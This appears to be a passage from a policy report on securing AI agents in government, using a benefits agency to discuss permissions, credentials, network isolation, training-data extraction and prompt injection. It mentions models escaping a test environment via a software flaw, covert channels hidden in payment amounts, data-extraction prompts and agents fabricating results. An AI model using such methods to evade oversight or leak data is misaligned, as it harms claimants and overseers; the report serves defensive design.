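An agency can follow least privilege and still break purpose limitation. For example, an AI agent might open only the current claimant's file, but a manager could have it use the claimant's health details to choose people for a marketing survey. Software can check which account is opening which file, but it usually can't check why. Purpose limitation therefore depends more on audits, and on tying access to something the software can recognise, such as a letter that is still being processed.

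The law may also define purposes loosely. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies use and disclose personal records, but exempts "routine uses" that they announce in public notices. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, convened 12 experts on AI and privacy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts warned that agencies could use this exemption to put data into AI systems far more widely than anyone intended.

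### How data reaches the model

The benefits agent can get data in four ways, and the permission check belongs in a different place in each.

The simplest way for data to reach an AI system is through the prompt, the text that staff or software put into the model's input. A caseworker might paste in an email or upload a scanned form. Checks have to happen before the text goes in, because the model can then repeat any part of it to whoever reads the output. The caseworker's own access rights limit what she can paste, and a filter can look for claimant numbers or restricted markings.

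The agent may also search stored documents. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software splits documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning, and it should drop any that the person is not allowed to open before adding the rest to the prompt. This works only if each passage keeps the permissions of its source document and the index updates when those permissions change. An agency that copies all its files into one index without their permissions has in effect opened them to every user. Checking the finished answer is a weaker safeguard, because the check may miss a forbidden passage that the model has paraphrased.

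For live records, the agent makes a tool call and ordinary software queries the database. The software can check the call before running it, but the database should check it too, so that limits on access apply whichever program sends the query. These limits can cover rows (this claimant only) and columns (payment history but not medical notes). A tool that takes a claimant number and returns five fields also gives the agent access to much less data than one that runs any query the model writes.

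Designers can easily overlook an agent's memory, meaning the notes it keeps between sessions. Suppose a caseworker changes teams and loses access to her old files. If the agent's memory still holds summaries of them, she can get the contents by asking the agent. The software therefore has to check permissions both when the agent writes a note and when it reads one. It would be safer to keep a separate memory for each case and delete it when the case closes.

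If the agency trained a model on claimants' records, the model could carry parts of them inside it, where none of these checks applies.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Each check compares a request with a set of permissions, so the agency has to decide whether the AI agent should use the caseworker's permissions, those of a shared account, or its own.

An agent that inherits its user's rights is easy to set up and can't do anything the user couldn't. But if caseworkers cover for absent colleagues, their accounts may have access to every file in the agency, and the agent would too. The logs would also record the agent's actions under the caseworker's name. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe an extreme case. Huawei Cloud warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the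 user's machine with the user's permissions unless it is isolated, so an attacker who compromises it gains full control of the machine.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It works when nobody is logged in, and the agency has only one set of permissions to manage. But because the same account handles every letter, and any claimant might write, it needs access to all 10 million files. It also depends on a secret key. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly.

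Maundrill (2026), in *CISA Details Incident Response to Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys*, reported that credentials for the government cloud of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had appeared in a public code repository. The case did not involve an AI agent, but an agent's key can leak in the same way. A key that expires after a few minutes will usually be useless by the time anyone finds it.

The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and temporary permissions. In the benefits agency, this could work as follows:

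1. A letter arrives, and ordinary software matches it to a claimant and her caseworker.
2. A permission service confirms that the agent is on the agency's register and that the claimant is in the caseworker's caseload.
3. The service issues a credential that lets the agent read this one file and propose one payment within the next 15 minutes.
4. The agent attaches the credential to each tool call, and the file store checks it before responding.
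5. The credential expires when the agent finishes the letter or the time runs out.

The credential should name both the agent and the caseworker. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, calls this "on-behalf-of" delegation, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The agent proves what it is and who authorised it, without impersonating the caseworker. Anyone reading the logs can then tell what the caseworker did from what the agent did for her.

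Checking every call takes little computing time. If each of the 100,000 letters a year needs ten calls and each check takes a twentieth of a second, the checks add up to about 14 hours a year. The engineering is the larger burden, because old databases may not accept temporary credentials.

This arrangement has two weak points. If someone writes another claimant's number on a letter, the software may issue a valid credential for the wrong file. The software should match letters to files by something harder to fake, such as a code printed on the agency's own forms. The permission service is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it can issue a credential for any file. The agency should keep that service out of the agent's reach, and the cyber agencies advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

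### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988, after a case involving a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in the directory that held the system's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The procurement agent described earlier, whose permissions the organisation checked only once, had the same flaw. Other agents had come to accept whatever it did, and the attacker's payments set off no alert because the agent had permission to approve them.

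The initial check established that the agent could approve payments in general, but it could not establish who would ask for a particular payment months later or whether that person had any right to it. Permissions can also change after the check. If the benefits agency suspends a caseworker at ten o'clock, an agent that loaded her permissions at nine will keep opening files for her until it restarts. The joint guidance calls this a stale "allow" decision. Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975 that a system should check every access, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier result.

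For every request, the software has to check the authority of whoever made it as well as the agent's own. If it checked only the agent, the procurement agent would pass each time, because it has the right to approve payments. This is why the caseworker's name goes in the credential. With both checks, a request from a compromised scheduling tool would fail, because no authorised person initiated it.

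Insiders can also exploit a confused deputy. A caseworker curious about a footballer's benefits could ask an agent with a service account to summarise his file, even though she can't open it from her own account. The request would fail if the agent could open only files that she was also authorised to see. This safeguard doesn't help when an attacker has taken over an authorised user's account, so large payments still need a limit or a second person's approval.

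### Least privilege for agents

The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, and the first is least privilege. Bengio and colleagues define this as limiting an agent's capabilities to "the minimum necessary for its current task and context", and the limit changes with the task. An agent that needs more must get explicit authorisation rather than rely on broad permissions granted at deployment.

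Several parties can share the work of limiting an AI agent's access to data. Developers should tie permissions to the task instead of the agent's lasting identity, and build in checks before each tool runs. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which actions need fresh approval. Cloud companies provide environments where the agent can run with restricted access to files and networks.

Saltzer and Schroeder had already tied privileges to the job, but an AI agent's job can change from one minute to the next. An agency can manage this when it knows the tasks in advance, as it does with letters. It is harder with a research assistant that takes open-ended questions, because something has to work out what each question requires. Google's approach, which Bengio and colleagues describe, matches permissions to what the user currently intends. If an AI model judges that intention, anyone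 who can mislead the model may be able to widen the permissions. Agencies would be safer using fixed lists of tasks where they can, and asking a person to approve anything that isn't on the list.

Bengio and colleagues found official support for least privilege in Singapore, the US and China, but no enforceable regulation that requires AI agents to follow it. Much of their evidence comes from government guidance and companies' descriptions of their own products. This evidence shows that experts and companies broadly agree on the principle, but does not measure how much applying it reduces harm.

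### How far the limits reduce exposure

Limiting each session to one caseload, instead of giving it a service account's access, reduces the loss from one compromised session by a factor of 50,000. The gain is much smaller if one flaw affects all 3,000 sessions at once, as calculated earlier.

A separate temporary permission for each letter would reduce the loss in both cases. The agency handles about 400 letters each working day, or 50 an hour. If each permission lasts 15 minutes, only about a dozen are active at any moment.

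| Arrangement | Files exposed by one compromised session | Files exposed by a flaw in every session |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | 10 million | 10 million |
| Session limited to a caseload | 200 | Up to 600,000 |
| Permission for each letter | 1 | About 12 at once, or 400 over a working day |

If the agent needs a separate permission for each letter, the number of files exposed depends on how quickly the agency notices a flaw. A flaw that copies every file the agent opens would expose about 8,000 files in four working weeks, which is still far fewer than 600,000. But a flaw in the permission service itself could again expose all 10 million.

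The agency could start by removing the agent's access to the 9.4 million files that are in nobody's current caseload. This would cut the agent's reach by 94% without affecting the 600,000 files that caseworkers are handling, and the agency could do it before building anything more elaborate. When someone with a dormant file writes in, a caseworker could reopen it.

### Harmless records that become sensitive together

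Broad access is more dangerous than the number of files suggests, because combining files can reveal information that no single file contains, which is known as the aggregation problem. Suppose 30 women with children move to the same address within a year and most leave after a few weeks. Each file shows only an ordinary change of address, but together the files reveal a refuge for women escaping violence, which a former partner might be trying to find.

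Combining records can also identify people whose names the agency has removed. If the 10 million claimants' dates of birth are spread evenly over 70 years, about 200 claimants share any given date of birth and sex. If the claimants are also divided among 1,000 districts of equal size, each combination of birth date, sex and district has an average of only 0.2 people in it. A given claimant would then have about an 82% chance of being the only one with her combination. Someone who knows these three facts about her could probably find her record.

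GAO's experts agreed that the aggregation of records was a major concern. People could always combine records, but doing it by hand took so long that most were never combined. AI can quickly compare large numbers of documents and draw inferences that appear in none of them. Governments have long recognised this problem in protecting secrets. US rules, for example, allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that needs protection.

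Ordinary permission checks handle this badly because each request may be legitimate even if the requests taken together are not. The benefits agency could limit how many different files a session can open in a day, and give the letter-handling agent no way to search by address. Analysts who need totals could use a separate system that does not report on groups of fewer than 20 people. These measures would not give complete protection, since someone with several accounts could use each one to collect part of the data.

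Technical tools help only partly. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they barely depend on any one person's data, but GAO's experts noted that it has inherent limits in balancing privacy with usefulness. They also noted that encryption doesn't address the risk of inference.

Federal policy also encourages agencies to combine data. Vought tells them to build the capacity to share their data for AI and to "maximize appropriate access". The word "appropriate" allows for limits, but an official who approves one more connection between databases may see only its benefit. The Dutch court's criticism that nobody independent had reviewed SyRI's combined data applies here too. An agency should assess what the AI system could infer from all its sources together, and repeat the assessment when it adds another source.

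### Data that leaves government

When an agency uses a model on a supplier's computers, a copy of every prompt leaves its own systems. The contract should specify how long the supplier keeps that text, who may read it, and whether the supplier may train models on it. Vought advises agencies to use contract terms that protect their data from unauthorised disclosure and stop suppliers from using it to train or improve commercial products without the agency's express permission.

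A ban on training doesn't limit how long the supplier can keep the data. If the benefits agency's supplier deletes text after 30 days, it will hold material from about 8,000 letters at any time, along with whatever the agent read from the files. An attacker who broke into the supplier's systems could take all of it. The agency should ask for the shortest retention period it can get and send only the fields the model needs. It will still rely partly on the supplier's word, because it can't easily confirm that every copy has been deleted.

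Staff can also send data outside government through public AI tools. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked "for official use only" but were not classified, unnamed officials told Politico, according to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*. The uploads triggered automated security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security investigated whether they had harmed government security. The result was not public when the story appeared.

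The department blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but Gottumukkala had special permission. CISA's spokeswoman said he used it under departmental controls, and that his use was "short-term and limited" and ended in mid-July 2025. Lacsina, in *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, dates the alerts to August, which is hard to reconcile with the spokeswoman's account. The Independent dates only the internal review to August, so Lacsina may have confused the two dates.

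Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February. He requested every uploaded document and the reasons for the permission, and asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. Nick Andersen replaced Gottumukkala later that month, according to CBS News' *Trump nominee to lead nation's cyber agency removed from post*, which does not give the uploads as the reason.

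The Independent warns that the upload could have exposed the material to ChatGPT's nearly one billion users. That seems unlikely for any single document, since OpenAI would have to train on it and the model would have to reproduce it for another user. It is more certain that the government no longer controlled every copy.

The exception determined who could use ChatGPT, but evidently did not stop that person from uploading restricted documents. The agency could have allowed ChatGPT for public text and used software to block any file with a restricted marking. An alert after the upload helps with the investigation but can't retrieve the file. Lacsina notes that the department had its own chatbot, DHSChat, configured to keep data inside federal systems.

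### What federal guidance leaves out

GAO's experts identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO judged that guidance from OMB could reasonably address ten of them. It found that, as of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed two of the ten and partly addressed the other eight.

The two were building the workforce's skills and using AI with privacy protections on a larger scale. The eight included testing models without exposing sensitive data, separating that data from the rest, measuring privacy, telling the public how agencies use their data, and balancing privacy against performance. OMB's guidance tells agencies to track the data their AI uses, but GAO found no discussion in it of the need to segment or isolate sensitive data so that unauthorised users can't reach it.

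GAO compared documents, so its result doesn't show how well agencies protect data in practice. An agency may separate its records carefully without OMB's advice, or ignore advice that GAO rated as complete. Still, in an earlier GAO survey, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies said they had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies. Officials at 13 of those agencies blamed a lack of federal guidance or of expertise. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share what they know. OMB did not comment on the draft.

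### Whether tight limits make assistants useless

GAO's experts accepted that removing data can noticeably reduce a model's performance. They said that useful predictions in health and finance often depend on intimate information. An AI assistant can't help decide a disability claim without access to the claimant's medical letter.

Least privilege doesn't require the agency to withhold that letter, because the task needs it. Cases are harder when nobody knows in advance what the task needs. For example, a letter about a joint claim may require the partner's file. If the agent simply refuses, the caseworker has to do the work by hand and may soon stop using the agent.

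The agency could instead let the caseworker approve access to one more file and record the reason. If 5% of letters need this and each approval takes two minutes, the agency's 3,000 caseworkers would together spend about 170 hours a year on approvals. At 50%, they would spend about 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. That is still manageable, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. If requests are frequent, the agency has probably set the limit in the wrong place and should change the standard permissions.

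Narrow permissions can also make an agent more useful, because the agency can safely supervise it less. In November 2026, Rojas, the USDA security lead who doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, suggested that minimum privileges could let agencies "keep a human out of the loop" for some work, MeriTalk reported. He said his department was basing agents' roles on what each agent has to accomplish. This is an official's plan rather than a measured result, but the reasoning is sound for actions that staff can easily undo.

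The claim that limits drive staff to unapproved tools is also plausible, but the ChatGPT case is weak evidence for it. Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, and his department offered an alternative. One official told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT, which suggests that having an approved chatbot doesn't satisfy everyone. The department had also restricted which tools people could use, which is different from restricting the data an approved tool can reach. A caseworker with no AI tool has a clear reason to paste a letter into a public chatbot. She has much less reason to do so if she has a good AI tool that opens only her own cases, since the public chatbot can't open any of the agency's files.

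## Isolating AI systems from other government systems

A permission check on a claimant's file covers only the requests that pass through it. If the benefits agent can also run code on the server that holds the files, or log in to a neighbouring system with looser checks, it may get the same data by another route. Isolation closes these routes by limiting which computers and programs the agent can communicate with.

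Agencies isolate systems to keep secrets in and to stop a failing system from affecting others, and the two aims call for different designs. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrates the difference with a payroll system. Confidentiality means an employee can't find out the boss's salary, while integrity means she can't change her own. He adds availability, which means the paycheques come out on time. An AI agent stuck in a loop could delay them by flooding the payroll system with requests, without reading or changing any records.

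### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

The best-known rules for secrecy come from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, presented a mathematical model of a secure computer, and later work refined it into two rules:

- No reading up: a program may read an item only if the program's secrecy level is at least as high as the item's.
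- No writing down: a program may write to an item only if the item's secrecy level is at least as high as the program's.

Suppose a program reads file A and writes to file B. The first rule requires level(A) ≤ level(program), and the second requires level(program) ≤ level(B). So level(A) ≤ level(B), and information can move only to the same level or a higher one.

The second rule, against writing down, is necessary because a program may do things its user doesn't know about. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that early shared computers could not stop someone with a low clearance from tricking a Top Secret user into releasing secrets through a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function. The rule works even if the program is malicious, so it also suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Sandhu recommends assuming that anything a program reads may end up in anything it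 writes.

Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect integrity. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the levels measure the damage an unauthorised change could do. Under the strict version of his policy, a program may not read items of lower integrity than its own or write to items of higher integrity. This prevents untrustworthy data from reaching trusted records, even through a chain of programs.

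Biba's example was a database of transport routes between US states. Many harmless programs need to read it, so it can't be very secret, but sabotaging it could disrupt military logistics in an emergency. Integrity also needs its own rules because, as Purdue University's *Integrity* points out, a program has to read a secret before leaking it but can corrupt data without reading anything.

The benefits agent could follow either set of rules while breaking the other. Suppose the agency treats letters, claimant files and payment records as confidential. It rates letters as low integrity, because anyone can write one, and payment records as high integrity.

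| What the agent does | Secrecy rules | Integrity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a letter, then changes a payment | Satisfied, because both are confidential | Broken, because untrusted text affects a trusted record |
| Reads payment records, then puts a claimant's details on the public website | Broken, because confidential data becomes public | Satisfied, because the data comes from a trusted source |

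Changing the agent's integrity level doesn't solve the problem in the first row. At a high level the agent may not read the letter, and at a low level it may not change the payment. Using a single label for both secrecy and integrity doesn't help either. Ray (2018) notes that the two sets of rules then conflict and no information can flow between levels, so each item needs two separate labels.

MITRE also considered a more flexible policy, in which a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. The benefits agent could start with the right to make payments and lose it when it opens a letter. Biba thought this awkward, because a program could lose access it needed for its work and recover only by restarting. That matters less for an agent that restarts for each letter. But the agent still couldn't make the payment after reading the letter, so a caseworker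 or a trusted program would have to.

### Barriers from strongest to weakest

An agency needs hardware and software to block the flows that such rules forbid. The usual barriers are listed here roughly from strongest to weakest. Most agencies would combine several.

An **air gap** means the system has no network connection to the outside. Remote attackers can't get in, and the system can't send data out by itself. According to Cryptosmith, some sites bought computers solely for highly classified work, despite the cost, to avoid leaks. But people still have to carry in updates and documents. In 2008 malicious software from a flash drive spread through the US military's classified and unclassified networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. An air gap also delays security fixes and prevents an AI supplier from monitoring for misuse.

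A **one-way link**, or data diode, carries data in a single direction. A common design puts a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow. An inward link lets a classified system receive news reports without sending anything back, but a hostile document can still get in and corrupt its work. Nobody can tamper with the system through an outward link, but the system can leak secrets through it. An agent that needs answers to its queries can't work across a one-way link.

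A **controlled gateway**, which US agencies call a cross-domain solution, passes selected data between networks of different classification. It may check the format, remove hidden content, look for classification markings and hold a document until a person approves its release. These checks work best on rigid formats such as map coordinates. Free text is harder to check because a model can paraphrase a secret and leave out the marking. The gateway is also attached to both networks, so a flaw in it can open an uncontrolled connection between them.

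A **network segment** is a group of machines behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. If an AI agent's segment has no connection to the payroll system, the agent can't log in there even with a stolen password. The firewall doesn't restrict traffic between machines in the same segment, and it can't detect misuse of a connection it allows.

A **sandbox** restricts a program on the machine where it runs, often by putting it inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a container (which is lighter but shares the host's operating system). It can keep an agent's code away from the host's files, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with passwords or tools placed inside the sandbox, and flaws in the surrounding software can let the agent out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw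 in other software the company hosted, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

**Limits on outgoing connections** let a system contact only approved addresses. They stop an agent from sending files to an attacker's server, but they don't prevent damage inside the agency. Stolen data can also leave through an approved service. For example, an agent that may use the agency's email server can email a file to anyone unless the server restricts recipients. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies list sending data out of the network among the actions that may need a person's approval, because mistakes can have serious consequences.

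### Why a classified network is not enough

The boundary around a classified network keeps outsiders away from an AI system, but it doesn't limit what the system can reach inside.

Suppose a defence ministry has a secret network with 200 databases, and an analyst needs six of them. If her AI assistant runs under a general network account that can open all 200, a mistake could give her the plans of a programme she has no need to know about. Even if she had the right clearance and no secret left the network, the ministry would have broken its own rules. A compromised assistant could also do more damage on this network than in an ordinary office, because the network holds the ministry's most valuable data.

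This weakness is older than AI agents. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) write in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that agencies have traditionally concentrated on defending the network's outer edge and given users broad access once they are inside. As a result, unauthorised movement between internal systems has been one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies.

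### Zero trust

Rose and colleagues recommend zero trust instead. Under this approach, an organisation assumes that an attacker is already on its network and gives no user, device or program access merely because of its location. Their guide is for civilian, unclassified systems, but they say the principles can improve security at any level of sensitivity.

The benefits agency's permission service, described earlier, already checks the agent's authority for each file. In a full zero trust design, the decision to allow access also depends on the state of the agent's machine and any signs of an attack, and the software can close an open connection if any of these conditions change.

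Permission to use one resource doesn't automatically give access to another. Rose and colleagues compare the traditional approach to an airport, where everyone who passes security can move freely around the boarding area. They want these areas of automatic trust to be as small as possible, which means moving the checks closer to each resource.

Segmentation determines which connections exist, and zero trust checks each request made over them. An agency that relies only on identity checks may let every device onto the network, where an attacker can look for weak systems or flood them with traffic. An agency can therefore build a zero trust network by putting each resource, or a small group of resources, in its own segment behind a gateway. Old databases may not work with individual gateways. An agency can put several behind one gateway, but users may then see resources they are not allowed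 to open.

Zero trust doesn't help when an authorised agent makes a harmful request. If a hostile letter causes the benefits agent to propose a payment, the request comes from the right program on a healthy machine, so it passes the identity checks. The agency still needs its payment limits.

### Separate domains and protected logs

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to segment their networks, separate high-risk agents into distinct domains, and run agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. In the benefits agency, an agent that handles payments would not share machines or accounts with one that answers staff questions about annual leave. The guidance doesn't specify what kind of barrier should separate the domains. A separate network segment may be enough for the payment agent, while an agent that handles the names of intelligence sources may justify an air gap.

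Preventing agents from changing logs requires integrity rules as well as the secrecy rules, which allow a program to write to something more secret than itself. Under the secrecy rules alone, an agent could damage a secret log that it can't read. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should record each call in a store that the agent can't access. The agent in the cyber agencies' patching scenario could then have installed the patches but not erased the evidence of what else it did. Some of the recorded text will still come from the agent, so another AI system reviewing the log could encounter the same hostile instructions.

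Isolation also limits unintended failures. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation closely connects agents that plan work, retrieve information and carry out actions. A small fault makes them repeatedly revise their plans and hand tasks to one another until the system runs short of computing resources and becomes less available. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which compromises a second agent and gains access to sensitive documents, resulting in a leak.

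The agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions, with strict controls wherever one hands work to another. They suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that gathers information is not the one that acts on it. Messages between agents should carry integrity and freshness checks. Without a freshness check, an attacker who can't forge a payment request might copy a genuine one and send it again.

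### Models trained on restricted data

A database can store salary and medical records separately and check a user's rights before opening either. Training a model on both mixes their influence into the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No part of the weights corresponds neatly to one record, so the software cannot withhold just the medical records from a user who is allowed to see only salaries. Developers can train the model to refuse questions about medical records, but refusal is a learned behaviour that a clever prompt may get around.

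Language models can reproduce text from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked 1,800 samples that seemed likely to contain memorised text. They found 604 that did, some of which included people's names and contact details. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that models reproduce more of their training data when the model is larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the prompt includes more of the original passage.

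Safety training doesn't reliably stop a model from revealing its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it sometimes began to output training data instead. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries.

These experiments recovered only a small fraction of the training data, mostly text from the public web. They don't show that an attacker could extract any particular secret. But even a small fraction can be a serious leak. If the benefits agency trained a model on all 10 million files and an attacker could recover one in 10,000, the attacker would get 1,000 people's records. The agency also couldn't be sure which records were at risk, because a better method might extract records that its own tests could not.

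One proposal is to train a separate model for each compartment and let people use only the models whose training data they are allowed to see. This follows from the rules for combining information. Sandhu says that a file containing both salary and medical data must carry both labels, and the same should apply to a model trained on both. The simplest safe policy is to let only people with access to both kinds of data use that model.

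Combining secrecy levels with project categories quickly produces many possible labels. Sandhu describes a scheme based on military practice in which four levels and eight categories allow 1,024 labels. Only 21 were in use, so an agency might need a few dozen models rather than a thousand. Testing and updating even that many is expensive, and a small compartment may have too little data to train a good model. A cheaper option is to share one general model and add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each compartment. The software must load only the adapters that match the user's access.

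The agency can often avoid training on restricted data by using a general model and supplying the relevant documents for each task, after checking permissions on the individual records. The weights then contain no agency secrets, although the agent's memory still needs the permission checks described earlier.

### Shared suppliers and shared models

Two compartments with no network connection between them may still depend on the same supplier. If both install that supplier's updates, a malicious or faulty update can reach both. If the supplier hosts both services, text from each may also end up in the same logs or be seen by the same support staff. A network diagram that shows only the agency's own cables and firewalls would omit these dependencies.

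Compartments that run separate copies of one model may also fail together, like the caseworkers' copies of the benefits agent. Using different models reduces this risk, though perhaps by less than expected, because suppliers often train on similar data with similar methods.

This matters especially when one AI system checks another. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. If the approving agents all use the same model, one deceptive letter may fool all of them. A different model would provide a more independent check, and ordinary software that enforces a fixed limit would often provide a better one.

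An agency can also install updates in one compartment a week or two before the next. The agency may then discover a faulty update while it affects only one compartment. But this delays security fixes in the other compartments, so the agency needs a faster procedure for urgent fixes.

Systems on separate networks can still exchange information through covert channels, which carry it by unintended means. Sandhu notes that the usual access rules don't cover these channels. For instance, two programs on a shared processor might communicate if one deliberately slows the machine down and the other measures the delay. An agency that needs to rule this out has to use separate hardware.

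### Counting what an agent can reach

The benefits agency can measure isolation by listing its systems and following the connections between them. Suppose it has 12 systems, and its agent has direct access to the letter inbox, claimant files, rules library, payment system and outgoing mail. The file system can also query medical reports and earnings records. The payment system can query the bank-details store and post to the general ledger. None of these systems checks who started the request, so the agent can reach nine of the 12. It can't reach fraud investigations, staff payroll or the audit logs.

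The agency splits the agent into a reader and a payer. The reader processes the letter and puts a payment request in a queue. Ordinary software checks the request before the payer can access it.

| Component | Direct access | Indirect access | Systems within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Letter inbox, claimant files, rules library, payment system, outgoing mail | Medical reports, earnings records, bank details, general ledger | 9 |
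| Reader | Letter inbox, claimant files, rules library | Medical reports, earnings records | 5 |
| Payer | Payment system, outgoing mail | Bank details, general ledger | 4 |

The two components together still reach nine systems, but an attacker who takes over one component can reach at most five. The attacker also loses the most dangerous combinations of access. The reading component can access medical reports but can't send mail, and the payment component can move money but never receives the letter.

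These counts leave out the queue, through which the reader can still cause a payment. The queue's checks determine how much the reader can do. For example, the queue might accept only a claim number, an amount and one of 20 reason codes, and reject any claim without a new letter, any amount over $50 and any payment that would take the day's total above $5,000. If it accepted free text and passed it on unchecked, an attacker could write a letter with instructions that reach the payer through the reader, and might regain influence over all nine systems.

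Because the requests have such a simple format, the payer probably doesn't need a language model. Ordinary software could make the payment and fill in a standard notice for the claimant. The agency would then have only one AI component to worry about, and it could not move money directly.

Later changes can easily undo the split. Suppose claimants keep asking whether their money is on its way, so an engineer lets the reader look up the answer in the payment system. The reader can now also reach the bank details and the ledger, so it has access to eight systems instead of five. If its account is read-only, it can't change a payment, but the agency has lost much of the secrecy it gained from the split. It would be safer for the payment system to publish a list of paid claim numbers, which the reader can check without connecting to that system.

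### Whether every useful connection reopens the boundary

A sceptic could say that isolation works only for AI systems nobody needs. An agent that can't receive letters or trigger payments is safe but useless, and each connection that makes it useful also gives an attacker a way in or out.

Access control theory makes some allowance for this. Under a strict rule against writing down, the benefits agent could not reply to a claimant, because a confidential file would influence a letter that leaves the agency. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) allowed exceptions only for programs that had been shown not to leak information in the way the rule was meant to prevent. Nobody can currently show this for a large language model. Sandhu describes an exception that suits AI better, in which information may move from a high level to a low one only through a separate process that removes the secrets.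 The agency can build and test that process without trusting the model.

The objection is too strong, because connections differ greatly in how much data they can carry. In the queue described above, a compromised reader could hide a message in its choice of amount and reason code. With 5,000 possible amounts in cents and 20 codes, each request could carry log₂(5,000 × 20), or about 17 bits, roughly two letters of text. At 400 requests a day, that is about 830 bytes, or a short paragraph. An ordinary email connection could send thousands of complete files in a day. The queue could still carry hidden messages, but far less data than email, and the agency can watch it for odd patterns.

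Even a small leak can matter, since a short paragraph is enough to hold a password or the name of an informant. The benefits agency can probably accept this leak, because an outsider would see only the few payments that reach their own account. An intelligence agency might not, and might choose a one-way link or an air gap instead, even though isolation makes it harder for officials to get information they need from another compartment.

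The objection is more convincing when connections accumulate. Twelve systems have 132 possible one-way connections (12 × 11), but 12 are enough to link them in a ring, so that each can reach every other, directly or through intermediate systems. Different teams could add these over several years, each for a good reason, and no single request would look dangerous. The agency should therefore recount how many systems each AI system can reach before it approves a new connection. It could also give each connection an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

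## Keeping untrusted content away from sensitive data and actions

Permission checks and network barriers limit what the benefits agent can reach, but an instruction hidden in a letter (prompt injection) can still steer how the agent uses that access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions somebody has authorised there. Checking who made the request, the remedy for a confused deputy, doesn't help either, because the caseworker did ask the agent to deal with the letter.

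The agency therefore also has to control what the text in a letter can influence.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. The data can leave by email or through a tool that loads an image from a web address.

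Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the organisation needs some other reliable check on them.

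Willison's version covers only data theft, while Meta's also covers harmful changes, such as when a letter makes the benefits agent pay the wrong person without leaking any data. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, but Meta allows it under supervision.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that handles someone's email. Its designers could let it read messages only from trusted senders, deny it access to the real mailbox, or require a person to check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent might research a question on the internet, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal records.

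An agent can appear to have only two of the properties when it has all three. For example, an agent that reads letters and changes payments has all three even if it never opens a claimant's file, because the payment system is itself a sensitive system. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may approve a warning without reading it.

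### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's email and documents. Because of the flaw, an outsider's email could cause Copilot to release sensitive data from the recipient's session without the recipient clicking on anything.

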